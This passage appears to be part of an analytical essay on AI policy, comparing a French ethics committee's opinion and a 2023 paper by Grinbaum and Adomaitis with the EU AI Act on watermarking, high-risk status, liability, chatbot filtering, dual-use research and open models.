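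Grinbaum wanted a mark that readers could check easily, but they do not yet have one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, researchers and schools, and it recognises only Claude's mark. Claude also marks its translations, so a chapter written by a novelist can carry the mark after Claude translates it into English. A positive result therefore shows that a machine processed the wording at some point, but it does not establish whether the author was a human or a machine, which is the distinction Grinbaum wanted to preserve.

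The law comes closer to his concern with responsibility in its rules for certain published texts. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest generally have to label it, unless people have reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to having a natural or legal person take that responsibility. A named editor is probably more useful to a newspaper reader than a watermark, since the reader can complain to the editor.

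### High-risk status and legal responsibility

The committee wanted the AI Act to treat all generative AI systems, and all foundation models on the market, as high-risk. The Commission's 2021 draft based risk on a system's intended purpose and listed sensitive domains. Foundation models fit that approach badly because they have no single purpose. The committee's proposal would have covered them all, but it would also have put a program that writes birthday poems in the same category as one that screens job applicants.

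The EU chose a separate regime instead. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models, roughly what the committee calls foundation models, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluating the models, testing them adversarially and reporting serious incidents. A system built on a general-purpose model is high-risk only if its use falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The committee had also asked developers to publish their test results when they release a model, whereas the Act mainly requires documentation for the authorities.

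The committee assigned legal responsibility to the providers of foundation models and to deployers, the organisations that put specific applications based on those models into use. It extended moral responsibility to designers and developers. Elsewhere in the opinion, it also counted users among those responsible, with shares of responsibility that depend on the case.

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) were more worried about making manufacturers responsible for too much. They objected that the Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would make a manufacturer responsible for every output, including those it could not have intended. This overstates the proposal, which would mainly have made it easier for victims to prove their case when someone was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The revised Product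 Liability Directive, which covers software, is due to apply from 9 December 2026.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare a developer's limited responsibility to that of parents for their children. The comparison fits poorly with Grinbaum's own position, because parents become less responsible as the child becomes more so, and he denies that a language model can ever take on any responsibility. Any responsibility the developer doesn't bear must therefore fall to another person or company, or to nobody. A list of who is responsible for what would help. Grinbaum and Adomaitis ask for criteria for sharing responsibility along the chain, but they don't propose any shares.

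### Filtering without over-policing

To reduce projection, the committee wanted suppliers to apply control and filtering mechanisms and to warn users about anthropomorphism. It also told designers to keep restrictions proportionate to proven risks and not to alter the language more than necessary, particularly for regulatory or ideological reasons.

These recommendations are in tension. The committee traces projection to language itself, so a filter could remove the cause only by removing the language. A narrower filter could stop a chatbot from claiming to be lonely or to love the user, but it would have to distinguish the chatbot's claims about itself from words it writes for someone else. Blocking every "I feel" would also spoil a first-person short story or a letter of condolence that the user had asked for.

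Proportionality could settle some cases, but the committee sets a demanding standard. It refers to "proven risks", and it has no figures for projection. By that standard, filters are easiest to justify where there is evidence of harm, for example to users with psychological conditions, and applying them to every user is hard to justify.

Grinbaum shares the committee's concern about impoverished language. According to the 2023 paper, he conceived its section of recommendations and Adomaitis edited it. According to that section, removing all "toxic" language produces "sterilized" language, which users then imitate. The section also requires that users never perceive a chatbot as a responsible person, "even by projection", but if projection is as spontaneous as he believes, no developer could guarantee that. Shortly after an objection to irrelevant disclaimers that disturb users seeking medical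 or legal advice, the section includes a recommendation that generalist chatbots shouldn't give such advice.

The AI Act avoids most of this problem by requiring less. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but they have no general duty under the Act to filter out signs of an inner life. On Grinbaum's account, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system would not stop projection.

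### Dual use, open models and the call for a pause

In the 2023 paper, Grinbaum and Adomaitis also propose a broader framework borrowed from biology, called "dual use research of concern". The term covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that threaten public health, the environment or national security. They don't think the mere possibility of misuse is enough to make research a concern, since kitchen knives are involved in many crimes but nobody blames the manufacturer. They look instead for the potential to cause harm on a large scale.

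Their main precedents are the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, published in 2005, and later experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between mammals. In both cases scientists defended dangerous work by citing its benefits for public health. They then adapt seven categories that American biosecurity advisers use. They replace making a population more susceptible to a pathogen with making society more dependent on AI-generated content, and disrupting immunity with outpacing fact-checkers and watermarks. They conclude that research on powerful language models belongs in the framework.

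Some of these translations are loose enough to cover search engines too. The analogy works better for specific abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, where evaluators can test what a model adds to an attacker's skills. The paper also cites Stanford's Alpaca as evidence that individuals can replicate a foundation model cheaply, but Alpaca's developers adapted an existing Meta model rather than training one from scratch.

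They acknowledge other limits. Governments could influence virologists through research grants, but private companies fund most large language models. Benefits are hard to quantify, and slow changes in how people speak fall outside any practical risk assessment. They still see symbolic and political value in the label, and recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse and independent human testers for unintended harm. The AI Act requires similar adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, with the legal force they feared any such framework would lack.

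The committee cited the paper when it discussed open access, the publication of models for others to use. It was convinced that openness helps researchers find flaws and promotes competition, but wanted to make it conditional on designers' awareness of the risks, with explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation. Awareness is a weak condition because it is hard to verify. The committee also recalled that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 because of possible misuse, and that others replicated its performance about six months later.

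Open models also make the marking duty less effective. The usual watermark is part of the software that selects the tokens, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out. Developers can try to train the mark into the model, but retraining may weaken it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, called for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Grinbaum and Adomaitis treated this as one of a series of such appeals. They compared it with the short-lived moratorium on genetic engineering that scientists called for in 1974 and replaced with safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and with the American funding freeze on some virus research, which ended in 2017 once the government had published rules. They did not endorse a pause themselves. They expected ambitious research to continue,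 and wrote that their classification did not mean anyone should prohibit it.
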